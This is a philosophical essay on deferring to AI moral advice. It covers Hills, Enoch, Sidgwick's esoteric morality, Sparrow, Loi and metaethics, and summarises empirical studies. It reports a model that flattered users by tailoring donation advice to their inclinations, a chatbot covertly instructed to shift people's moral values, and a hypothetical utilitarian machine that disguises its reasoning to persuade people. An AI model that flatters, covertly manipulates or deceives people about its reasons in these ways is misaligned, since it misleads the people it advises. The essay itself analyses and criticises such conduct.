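In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills grants that people can get moral knowledge from others but argues that they don't get moral understanding this way. Moral understanding means grasping why a moral claim is true well enough to apply the reasons to new cases. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can, unlike someone who only took a friend's word for it, follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what the same reasons imply about, say, leather shoes.

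Hills argues that understanding is worth wanting because it helps people act well in new situations and justify themselves to others. It also lets them do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, which she takes to be central to good character.

The point about new situations is weaker against machines than against friends. A friend isn't always around, but a person who had given up dogs on a machine's advice could ask it about horses. She might lose some moral skill by asking every time, but she would still have guidance. The point about justification is stronger against machines. If her daughter asks why they can't get a puppy, she can say only that the machine has usually been right.

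The point about acting for the right reasons also applies here, but it doesn't show that the owner should keep buying dogs. Hills's argument is strongest when a person could think the matter through but takes someone's word for it instead. Here nobody can think it through, so the owner won't understand the reasons for stopping whether she stops or carries on.

In a 2014 paper, Robert Howell imagined a similar machine called "Google Morals", an app that gives the right answer to any moral question. He doesn't deny that its users could do the right thing, but he worries about their virtue, because a belief taken from an app may have no connection to the user's feelings or to the rest of her character. That seems right about the dog owner, who would presumably still find puppies delightful.

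Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, turn the complaint that language models are bullshitters into an objection to deferring to them. This objection has no force against a machine with a record of reliability, since people can rely on a thermometer even though it has no interest in the temperature.

#### The defences of deference

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that people should sometimes defer to another person's moral judgement because doing so reduces the risk of wronging others. Suppose a man has to decide whether to support a war, and he knows that his friend has judged past wars much better than he has. If he relies on his own judgement, he is more likely to help bring about something terrible. Even if he does so because he wants to understand the matter for himself, other people bear the risk of his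 moral education. Enoch agrees that there is something less than ideal about a person who has to defer, but he still thinks that such a person ought to do it.

This argument doesn't require the adviser to be human, so it carries over to machines better than any other argument in the debate. But it needs amending when everybody defers to the same machine. If a million people each rely on a different friend, many of the friends' mistakes will cancel out, but if they all rely on one machine, they will all repeat its mistakes, and nobody will be acting differently for comparison. The risk to others, which was Enoch's reason for deferring, then becomes a reason for some people to keep making up their own minds.

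What the machine recommends also matters. If it wrongly concludes that people shouldn't keep pets, those who defer to it lose some companionship, but if it wrongly approves of experiments on prisoners, they will do something dreadful. A machine therefore needs a much better record before people should trust it when it permits something they would otherwise think wrong.

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) begins with how ordinary it is to take moral advice. People who suspect that self-interest is clouding their judgement ask a friend what they ought to do, and then do it. This seems sensible, and sometimes admirable. Sliwa argues that it can't be wrong in general to take moral claims on trust, so whatever is odd about the meat-eater must come from something else in his case.

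Sliwa's defence fits Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser very well. It is less helpful with the pets verdict, because people who ask a friend for advice can usually see roughly what sort of reason the friend might have, and they can ask what it is. Sliwa shows that deference isn't strange in itself, but of the two, only Enoch's argument could justify giving up pets for reasons that no human will ever grasp.

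### Theories that work better in secret

The discussion so far assumes that the machine reports its conclusions. If its purpose is to improve what people do, withholding them might work better.

Henry Sidgwick saw the problem in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and sometimes that act is a lie. But if everyone believed that lying was right whenever it did more good than harm, people would misjudge in their own favour, tell far too many lies and stop trusting each other. The theory therefore implies that most people shouldn't believe it. Sidgwick accepted this, and added that the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret.

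Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In his view, Sidgwick's theory needs an elite that knows the real reasons for the rules and a population that doesn't, and the elite could not openly explain the arrangement to the people living under it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that it can sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, and that this implication doesn't make a theory false.

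They may well be right that it isn't false, but as a plan for machines it is worse than what Williams complained about. Sidgwick's elite could at least argue among themselves, whereas if a machine kept the theory secret, there might be nobody who knew it and could object to it.

A utilitarian machine would also have a practical reason to hide its utilitarianism. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted both human and AI advisers less when their advice rested on utilitarian principles. Such a machine might get more people to act on its conclusions by presenting them in the language of rights and duties.

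But this would undermine the case for deferring to the machine. The dog owner's calculation assumed that the machine condemns a practice because the practice is wrong. If it sometimes condemns harmless practices because it would be useful for people to think them wrong, she can no longer rely on the 95% figure, and she can't work out the right one because the theory is secret. If people are supposed to trust the machine without understanding it, it has to tell them what it actually concludes.

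### Laws that rest on reasons nobody understands

The dog owner may give up her dog on a machine's advice, but a government that bans dogs on that advice and fines the people who keep them is forcing others to follow it.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who issues rules nobody can understand has failed to make law, since people can't obey a rule if they can't tell what it requires. This argument would be decisive if the rule itself ran to forty thousand pages, but "No pets" is clear, and only the justification for it is obscure.

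Joseph Raz's account of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is the most favorable to machines. He holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act on the reasons that apply to them better by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. This is why a pilot should obey air traffic control. If the machine is more reliable than people about pets, it might be a legitimate authority on them too. Raz makes an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly, and some would include much of morality among these.

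David Estlund denies that knowing best entitles someone to be in charge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their other views. John Rawls set a similar condition for the use of state power. People cannot accept an argument that none of them can follow, so the argument against pets could not meet this condition. A government could at most offer an argument about the machine's record.

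Governments already enforce rules for reasons that most citizens can't follow. Few people could explain the chemistry behind the ban on the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but those who could checked each other's work, and anyone with enough patience could have joined them. No such group of people can explain and check the reasoning behind the pets verdict.

A parliament could still vote for the ban because of the machine's record. The decision would be legitimate in one ordinary sense, since voters could throw out the politicians who made it. That seems good enough for a minor precaution, such as a tax on new puppies, but it seems a poor basis for sending someone to prison, because nobody in the courtroom could tell her what she had done wrong.

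### What people do with a machine's moral advice

None of this would matter in practice if people ignored machines' moral conclusions, and in studies people often say they would. Myers and Everett found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote: "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People object less when a machine only checks whether others have followed moral rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people in which the average preference for an AI was about 47 for checking compliance and 34 for making moral decisions.

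Landes and colleagues gave 189 people six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice recommending either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after generous advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

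Their second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether a bad record would make a chatbot's advice less influential. Participants first asked the chatbot about other problems, and it gave half of them ridiculous answers, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. That half thought much less of the chatbot, but its later advice on a dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This weakens the case for deference, which depends on people paying attention to an adviser's record.

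The third experiment gave 663 people selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. Some people got sensible reasons, some got only a restatement of the dilemma, and some got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Sensible reasons were no more persuasive than none. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when the advice came without reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough.

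Advice without reasons may have prompted people to give more weight to a reason they already had, which would also explain the result. The main reason to sell a laptop for $300 rather than $200 is the extra $100, and participants could see that without a chatbot's explanation. To test deference properly, researchers would need a dilemma in which participants couldn't supply the reasons themselves, as with the pets verdict.

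An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using answers that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022.

| Advice that people read | Said pushing was right, when told to push | Said pushing was right, when told not to |
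|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| From a "moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| From a "moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, and giving an argument for it added almost nothing. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a horrible choice welcome any way to escape it. However, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations influenced moral judgements less when they came without an explanation, and that recommendations with reasons were about as influential as pressure from other people.

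Talking to a chatbot can have lasting effects on people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The participants didn't know that the chatbot had been instructed to make lenient judgements stricter and strict ones more lenient. Among the 26 people who had given lenient ratings and returned two weeks later, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Strict ratings fell by less, from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had only made neutral conversation. The sample is small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend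 to drift anyway, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

All these studies measured what people said about other people's behaviour or about imaginary cases, and the effect disappeared when real money was involved. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People who talked to the AI rated it as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than people who talked to a human adviser rated theirs. But they pledged £25.80 on average, against £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after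 none, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

One reason, judging from the chat logs, may be that the model changed its conclusions to suit the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to it directly, it gave the whole £97 prize to charity in all 20 trials. When it advised people who presumably wanted to keep some of the money, the figures it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' figures. It also affirmed what people were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the humans. Whether or not giving away the whole prize is right, a machine that adapts its conclusions in this way can't correct people's morals.

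People sometimes prefer an adviser that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. When participants had to pick one adviser to consult, their most common choice, at 40%, was the one that argued from the participant's values for the decision those values seemed to oppose. The adviser that shared both their values and their likely decision got 31%. Participants were more cautious about handing over control. They refused all three advisers in 38% of choices when the adviser would act for them, compared with 12% when it would only be consulted on a task.

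That preference may not survive when a verdict conflicts with what people already believe. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended on how well it fitted their prior beliefs and how positively they felt about AI in general. A machine's verdict that keeping pets is wrong would therefore be least likely to persuade devoted dog owners, the people who would most need persuading.

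## The view that the value lies in people's own reasoning

Suppose a man has let his brother down badly and asks a machine whether he should apologise. The machine correctly concludes that he should and lists the reasons, and he apologises. If the brother then finds out how he decided, he may well feel cheated even though the answer was right, because he wanted the man to see for himself what he had done.

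Some people think much of the value of ethics lies in people's own reasoning. If machines supplied a complete and correct moral theory, and everyone accepted it and acted on it, people would hold correct moral opinions without ever having had to think about them. Spiegel (2026) asks two questions in the title *Can we automate philosophy through AI? And should we want to?*, and someone who holds this view could accept that we can and still deny that we should.

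People who hold this view often conflate three claims that need different defences. The first is that working through moral questions is a means to good character. This is partly a claim about cause and effect, so it fails if people can become just as good some other way. The second is that moral reasoning is valuable for its own sake, as friendship is, even when it improves nobody. That could be true and still count for little against a large benefit, since most people would give up an afternoon's reflection to save a life. The third is that a person's own reasoning is part of what makes something ethics, in the way that playing is part of practising the piano. If so, better machines wouldn't help, just as listening to a better recording still isn't practice. But a machine's theory could still be worth having, as a recording is, even if it isn't ethics.

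### Socrates, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche

Loi cites Socrates, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche as one tradition in which philosophy depends on the person doing it, but the three have less in common than this grouping suggests.

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that the unexamined life is not worth living. He examined people as much as claims. In the *Laches*, one character warns that anyone who talks with Socrates, whatever the subject, ends up having to account for the way he lives. The general Laches then tries to define courage and fails. A machine could have given him a flawless definition, but then he wouldn't have discovered that he didn't know what courage was, despite being famous for his bravery.

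Socrates also wanted the definition itself, though. In the *Euthyphro* he asks what piety is so that he can use the answer as a standard for judging actions, and nothing suggests he would have minded where it came from. In the *Meno* he even grants that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. But he says people don't keep true beliefs for long unless they work out why they are true. So someone who took their moral beliefs from a machine might easily be argued out of them.

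Kierkegaard cared more about how a person holds a belief. In the *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846) he tells of a patient who escapes from an asylum and decides to prove his sanity by saying something undeniably true. He puts a ball in the tail of his coat, and each time it bumps against him he says, "Boom! The earth is round!" He is right every time, but the doctor still thinks he is mad. Kierkegaard's point is that truth isn't enough, at least in ethics and religion, if the person has no serious relation to it. But the problem in the story is with the man, and a sailor who overheard his claim could still have used it to navigate.

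Nietzsche is the oddest ally of this view. He wrote in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) that every great philosophy so far had been "the confession of its originator", a kind of unconscious autobiography. He was partly making fun of philosophers, who he thought presented their own desires as the results of cold logic. But if he was right, someone who wants moral truth has a reason to look for an author with fewer desires.

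### Whether moral reasoning makes people better

An essay from the Prindle Institute cites Aristotle's observation that people can produce something grammatical by chance or with someone else's guidance. A tourist who copies a Greek sentence from a phrasebook writes correct Greek without knowing the language. Similarly, a surgeon who reads a patient's name off a screen gets the name right without knowing it.

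A commenter at Leiter Reports (2026) gives the example of a man who asks an AI why rape is wrong. He will probably get a fairly complete answer. If he thinks the question through himself, or with others who care about it, the commenter expects his attitude to women in vulnerable situations to change too. This change goes beyond the moral understanding that Hills values, because it involves what he notices and feels as well as what he can explain.

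An obvious reply is that many people never do any moral philosophy, and plenty of them are kind and honest. Those who do it for a living don't seem to be any better. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, calls the gap between expertise in ethical theory and wisdom the skeleton in the closet of applied ethics, even though he thinks machines can't do ethics. In Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust's survey of American professors, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy and 33% of philosophers who didn't specialise in ethics. Doing ethics for a living seems to go with a large difference in opinions about eating meat but a small difference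 in how often people eat it.

However, some evidence suggests that studying an ethical question can change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for fifty minutes, and some students also watched a video. The researchers then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. In the meat group, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%.

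So an hour or so of moral philosophy can change what people do. But these students read and discussed somebody else's argument, and they could have done the same with an article by a machine. Most people have always left ethical theory to a few others, such as Kant, and nobody thinks their characters suffered for it. The claim about character is a good reason not to let a machine do all of one's everyday moral thinking, but a poor reason to object to a machine writing a theory.

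### Whether it is valuable for its own sake

Someone could accept all this and say that moral reasoning was never meant to improve behaviour. The philosopher Mitchell-Yellin, commenting on Kaufman's post, argues that even if philosophy aims at truths, philosophers may gain something valuable in itself by working them out, and this may be worth more than the time AI would save.

In a later comment, Mitchell-Yellin distinguishes a philosophical work's value to its author from its value to its readers. An author might refuse to use AI because it would spoil the work for her, and a reader might not care how she wrote it, without the two disagreeing. This distinction greatly weakens the reply that a work's origins don't affect its soundness, because readers can rely on that reply but it doesn't address what the author loses.

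Asking whether better machines would change someone's mind helps show why they prefer human work. As another Prindle Institute essay points out, a person who prefers human writing because AI prose is repetitive may stop preferring it once the prose improves, but a person who values the human activity itself won't.

Even so, it is awkward to weigh the value of reasoning for its own sake against other people's interests. If using the wrong discount rate will kill people, and a machine could find the right one this year, it would be hard to justify to the victims a fifty-year delay that let philosophers do the rewarding work themselves. The argument is stronger for questions on which nobody's life depends.

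A machine that does ethics also leaves people free to do it themselves, just as people still play chess now that computers can. But they might stop bothering, which would be one case of the loss of value from automated work that Lederman (2026) dreads in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*.

### Problems that belong to one person

Sparrow argues that human reasoning is part of what makes something ethics, using an argument he takes from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow begins with a man called Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will most likely live for another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though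 he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and has no idea what to do.

A friend tells Adam about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. The app very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam does what it recommends and sleeps soundly that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of paying off a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a reliable garage decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles seem sensible, but Adam seems like a caricature of someone thinking about a moral problem.

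Sparrow's explanation is that anyone competent can do Brian's sums for him, because whatever counts as a reason for one person doing the sums counts for everyone else, whereas Adam's dilemma is his own to resolve. If Brian's app turns out to be wrong, he can tell himself that he acted on the best information he had, but if Adam comes to think he chose wrongly about his father, he will feel remorse for what he did, however good the app was.

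Sparrow still thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that Adam can't make his choice right by approving of it. But he follows Gaita in treating shallowness, sentimentality and meanness as ways of being wrong about a moral question, while most people would call them causes of mistakes. On this view, Adam's shallowness would be a fault even if the app had picked the right option, unlike an engineer's carelessness, which matters because the bridge might fall down.

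The example is powerful, but much of its force comes from Adam's sound sleep. If he had lain awake for a week, gone through the app's reasons, called his aunt, and then followed the app's recommendation, he would no longer look like a caricature, though the app would have contributed just as much. Using the app instead of thinking was shallow, and he could have used a priest in the same way. Adam's choice also affects the three people waiting for organs, who need him to choose rightly and won't care much how deeply he thought about it.

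The bigger difficulty is that Sparrow's argument is about decisions, whereas automated ethics would mainly produce theories. He accepts that explaining a theoretical idea such as expected utility can help someone like Adam, and that advice of this kind "may be delivered by anyone: its value is independent of its source". Most of what moral philosophers publish falls into this category. Sparrow adds that such advice is too often "mere words" that move nobody, but in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues, advice from ChatGPT influenced people's judgements about as much as advice from a supposed moral advisor, and perhaps too easily.

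Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "What should I do?" A person may be asking which option the relevant considerations favour, and somebody else could answer that. Or she may already know what they favour and be deciding whether to do it, which only she can do. Suppose she is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. A machine could list every consideration and even predict which ones she would find relevant, but she would still have to settle which matter more to her. She can't avoid deciding by resolving always to obey the machine, because she would still have to decide whether to act now or later, and how.

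Queloz thinks this personal part grows when values conflict. If truthfulness conflicts with kindness and there is no common scale for weighing them, no formula can settle the matter, and the person who has to act must judge which is more important in that case. He concludes that it sometimes matters more that a decision is ours than that it is the best one.

He seems to be right that nobody can take the final step for someone else, but human philosophers never did that either. A reader who finishes Kant still has to decide whether to keep her promise, and she would have to even if a machine had written the book. The argument also barely applies to questions that aren't any particular person's, such as how much a government should discount future deaths, because the officials who answer them aren't trying to discover what sort of people they are.

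### A life behind the words

Sparrow also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. After twenty-seven years in prison, Nelson Mandela urged South Africans to reconcile with their oppressors. Similar words on a greeting card would probably move few people. Sparrow's own example is a sentiment that is profound from a moral exemplar but banal on a tea towel.

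Following Gaita, he says that some people have "something to say" on a moral subject because they stand behind their words, and the lives they have led give those words weight. He thinks machines can't do this because they don't have lives that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could transform, and they have no faces or bodies to show whether they are serious or glib. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, since nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one.

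The reply from soundness is that a greeting card telling people to forgive is right if they ought to forgive. Soundness also explains part of Mandela's authority, because his life was evidence. He knew how hard reconciliation is, and he showed that a person can do it. A machine could report this evidence as well as any biographer. But if it asked people to make peace with their oppressors, they could reply that this was easy for it to say, which they couldn't say to Mandela. This difference matters when morality requires a sacrifice, but hardly at all when the question is whether average utilitarianism has absurd consequences.

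The point about faces is much weaker. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the Book of Ecclesiastes, yet people have found wisdom in it for over two thousand years. Sparrow says a machine could at most give ethical advice the way a book can. He means this as a severe limit, but books have changed many lives.

Kaufman makes a literary version of the argument. He holds that philosophers express a history, an outlook and a voice in their work as much as they examine a subject, so it is crucial where their ideas come from and how they put them. He thinks philosophers can hope to last only through their distinctive voices. This is plainly true of Montaigne and Nietzsche, but less true of Edmund Gettier. Philosophers still teach his paper on knowledge, although few of them could say anything about his outlook.

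A commenter under Kaufman's post, calling himself Roger of Invisible America, argued that understanding, first-person experience and intellectual voice are more than minor gaps that bigger models will close, and that a machine "with nothing to live for" can't supply them. Another commenter ran his comment through a detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Roger didn't say whether that was correct. He replied that "100% AI-generated" was a label and not an argument, and that it made none of his sentences false.

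He was right about the sentences. But if a machine wrote them, readers who took them as a report of what someone had found in his own experience misunderstood what they were reading. Loi puts the general worry well: AI can produce "an argument that no agent stands behind".

A commenter at Daily Nous gave Claude a half-written paper to see how it would continue, and sometimes couldn't follow the reasoning. The commenter had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author would make sense in the end and be worth the effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's writing. This is a loss for readers, but it comes from unreliability, so it should fade if models stop writing nonsense. No similar problem would make it harder for a machine to ask for a sacrifice.

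### Feeling and conversation

Kaufman also argues that obligation, virtue and beauty all presuppose human feelings and perceptions, and he asks how software could help a philosopher understand things it can't "feel, see, hear, or care about". His objection bears on what ethics is for, as well as on whether a system without feelings could find the right answers. If ethics is an attempt by creatures who can suffer to work out how to live with each other, a system with nothing at stake is at best an outsider to that attempt.

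Someone who lacks an experience can still help those who have it. A male obstetrician can help a woman through childbirth, and a philosopher who has felt grief could use objections from a program that hasn't. But this reply only works when a philosopher with the relevant feeling is involved, and fully automated ethics would involve no one with that feeling unless the machines themselves turn out to feel something.

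Kaufman is exasperated by colleagues who see no difference between consulting an AI and consulting other people. Some have two dozen philosophers down the corridor and still prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". He thinks they have lost the idea of philosophy as a Socratic exercise. Michel Xhignesse adds in the comments that research assistants learn the trade partly by doing the dull work that people now want to give to machines.

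*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems that behave like a good philosophy tutor, who doesn't try to convince anyone of a particular view. People could change their minds in response to the system's questions, and the views they reached would still be their own. AI Impacts doubts that foreseeable language models will produce philosophy good enough to interest us on their own, and wants them to help people orient themselves in thinking. Philosophers interviewed over three years for *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions* (2025) took a similar view. One called AI an excellent "mirror" that had forced them to ask what kind of thinking only humans can do. Their answer was the kind that comes with confusion, suffering and a commitment to life.

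A tutor and a mirror both assist people, so neither answers Kaufman's objection to full automation, in which systems argue with each other and people receive the result. The better answer is that people could then argue about the result. Aristotle's books have started many conversations among people who never spoke with him. A machine's theory of what we owe to future people could do the same, provided that people argue with it instead of treating it as settled.

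### Whether judging outputs alone takes a side

Loi argues that philosophers haven't settled whether human reasoning is essential to ethics, and he doesn't try to prove that it is. He says that anyone who judges work by its outputs alone treats the question as settled.

Loi distinguishes constitutive rules, which make an activity what it is, from rules that merely regulate it. He takes his examples from a 2016 paper on cognitive enhancement by Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues. A person who covers the course on roller-skates has not run a marathon, because the ban on wheels is constitutive. The rule that a football match lasts ninety minutes is arbitrary, and a match of eighty minutes would still be football. Most rules fall somewhere between these, and people disagree about where. Loi asks whether doing one's own thinking is essential to ethics, as running is to a marathon, or is more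 like the ninety-minute rule, and he sees no neutral way to decide.

Loi describes ethical inquiry as an "essentially contested concept", W. B. Gallie's 1956 term for a concept whose proper use competent people keep disputing. Philosophers disagree about what ethical inquiry is, since expressivists deny that it tracks moral facts. They also disagree about what it demands of the inquirer, since the tradition of Socrates and Kierkegaard requires personal engagement. Loi accepts that if ethics tracks truth and philosophers agree on how to evaluate the results, nobody needs to know how an author reached them. He objects to people who treat these conditions as established. He calls this bad faith when they can see that the dispute is still open, using Sartre's term for refusing to acknowledge what one is in a position to see.

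Loi's argument from expressivism doesn't work very well. Loi claims that if there are no moral facts to check outputs against, what matters is how people form their commitments. But an expressivist can assess a machine's argument against discounting much as anyone else would, by asking whether she shares the commitments in its premises and whether she could coherently keep them while still discounting. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the two expressivists Loi cites, worked hard to show that expressivists can make sense of moral mistakes, and their view doesn't require the author of an argument to be human.

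Loi's argument then rests mostly on the tradition of personal engagement. He says its place in the canon shows that it is a legitimate option, which is fair, although canonical philosophers have been wrong about a great deal. He needs to show only that the dispute is still open. But a journal that rejects a machine's paper because no person did the reasoning also takes a side in that dispute.

There may also be less to settle than Loi supposes, because ethics could be more than one activity. Roller-skates would disqualify a runner in a marathon, where the point is to run. But the legendary messenger who ran from Marathon to Athens with news of a victory would have been right to wear them if he'd had them, because his purpose was to deliver the news. Similarly, a hospital that must allocate a kidney tonight needs an answer, while a man who owes his brother an apology has to do the reasoning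 himself.

Loi doesn't want to ban AI from ethics, and he concedes that people who care only about truth may be right. For simple arguments in applied ethics, he thinks checking the output may be enough. For complex work, he wants authors to publish a record of how they used AI, so that each school can judge the result by its own standards. The record should show where a human exercised judgement, how the work developed, and whether the author understands and endorses it. Some readers would look for places where the author caught the model's mistakes, and others for signs that the questions were the author's own or for ingenuity in how the author set up the inquiry. Loi thinks this variety would make records harder to fake, because a model could easily invent a plausible number of human corrections but would struggle to satisfy readers looking for such different things.

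If ethics were fully automated, an accurate record of how a theory was produced would show no human judgement between the choice of question and the final verdict. A reader in the Socratic tradition could stop reading there, since no person had examined anything, while a reader who wanted the truth about discounting would skip the record and read the arguments.

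## Whether a machine could reach moral truths without human responses

People's belief that it is wrong to torture a dog usually starts with a response, such as horror at the thought of it or a sense that it is obviously wrong. A machine may have no such responses, or only imitations of human ones. How much this matters depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does.

### What each metaethical view asks of a machine

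According to moral realism, torturing a dog would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares such moral truths to theorems. If a proof is correct, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result. But Sekatskaya sees only "a decent chance" that humans and machines would agree about morality even if realism is true, because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question.

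A proof also needs premises. A machine could know everything about the dog's nerves and still have no grounds for calling the torture wrong unless it accepted some moral claim, such as that causing pain for fun is wrong. So on the realist view, the machine needs intuitions that track the moral facts, meaning that it tends to find true moral claims plausible and false ones implausible.

Some realists think moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H2O, and hope to do without special moral intuitions. If goodness were some measurable kind of wellbeing, a machine could measure it. But somebody would first have to find out which natural facts are the moral ones. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that these realists do this by relying on the moral judgements they already have. The machine would therefore still need reliable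 intuitions.

A machine might also discover a moral truth and not care about it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) raises this possibility as a problem for the hope that a superintelligent AI would spare humanity once it understood that killing everyone was wrong. Humanity would have good reason to worry about such a machine, but the machine could still do ethics.

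Kantian constructivism requires much less of a machine. On this view, moral truths follow from what any agent must accept to act for reasons at all. A machine that understood what acting for reasons involves could therefore work out moral truths without feelings or any knowledge of human beings.

On ideal observer views, an act is right if an observer in ideal conditions would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. A machine would need data about people to predict what such a person would approve of. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. Delphi learned to predict what people think, which may differ from what they would think if they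 were better informed and less biased.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that ethics would be easier for machines if moral truths depended on people's attitudes, because what people would care about in other circumstances can be verified. This seems too optimistic. Researchers can give people a few more facts and see whether their views change, but they can't make anyone fully informed and perfectly impartial and then ask what that person cares about.

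A machine might not have to start with the right metaethical view. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. If the AI concluded that there were probably no suitable moral truths, it would either shut itself down or do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. But the AI would still have to judge whether such truths exist, one of the hardest questions in philosophy, to know which instruction applied.

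If expressivism is true, a machine's sentences about right and wrong express moral judgements only if the machine has attitudes or commitments of its own. Lu thinks the view fits machines badly, since a machine could be good at moral reasoning without emotions or desires. But Lu also says a machine with its own ethics would have intentions, plan-like states that commit it to acting. In Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism, moral judgements express plans, so Lu's machine seems to have roughly what Gibbard requires. A machine with no commitments could still write arguments that move people who have them, as a speechwriter can for a politician whose views he doesn't share.

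All four views allow machines to do ethics without people taking part. They differ on whether a machine could also do it without human text and human standards.

| View | What the machine needs | Nobody takes part in the work | No human text in the training | No human standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Intuitions that track independent facts | Possible | Possible, if reliable intuitions can come from somewhere else | Possible, because the facts set the standard |
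| Kantian constructivism | An understanding of what acting for reasons involves | Possible | Possible | Possible, because agency sets the standard |
| Ideal observer views | Data on what people would approve of in ideal conditions | Possible | Possible only with other data about people, such as records of what they do | Impossible, because human approval is the standard |
| Expressivism | Attitudes of its own | Possible | Possible, but its attitudes might be nothing like human ones | Possible, but people would still judge the results by their own attitudes |

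### Hooker's argument that autonomous machines are ethical

If the Kantian view is right, a machine that can act for reasons has everything it needs to work out ethics. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, goes further and argues that a truly autonomous machine would also behave ethically.

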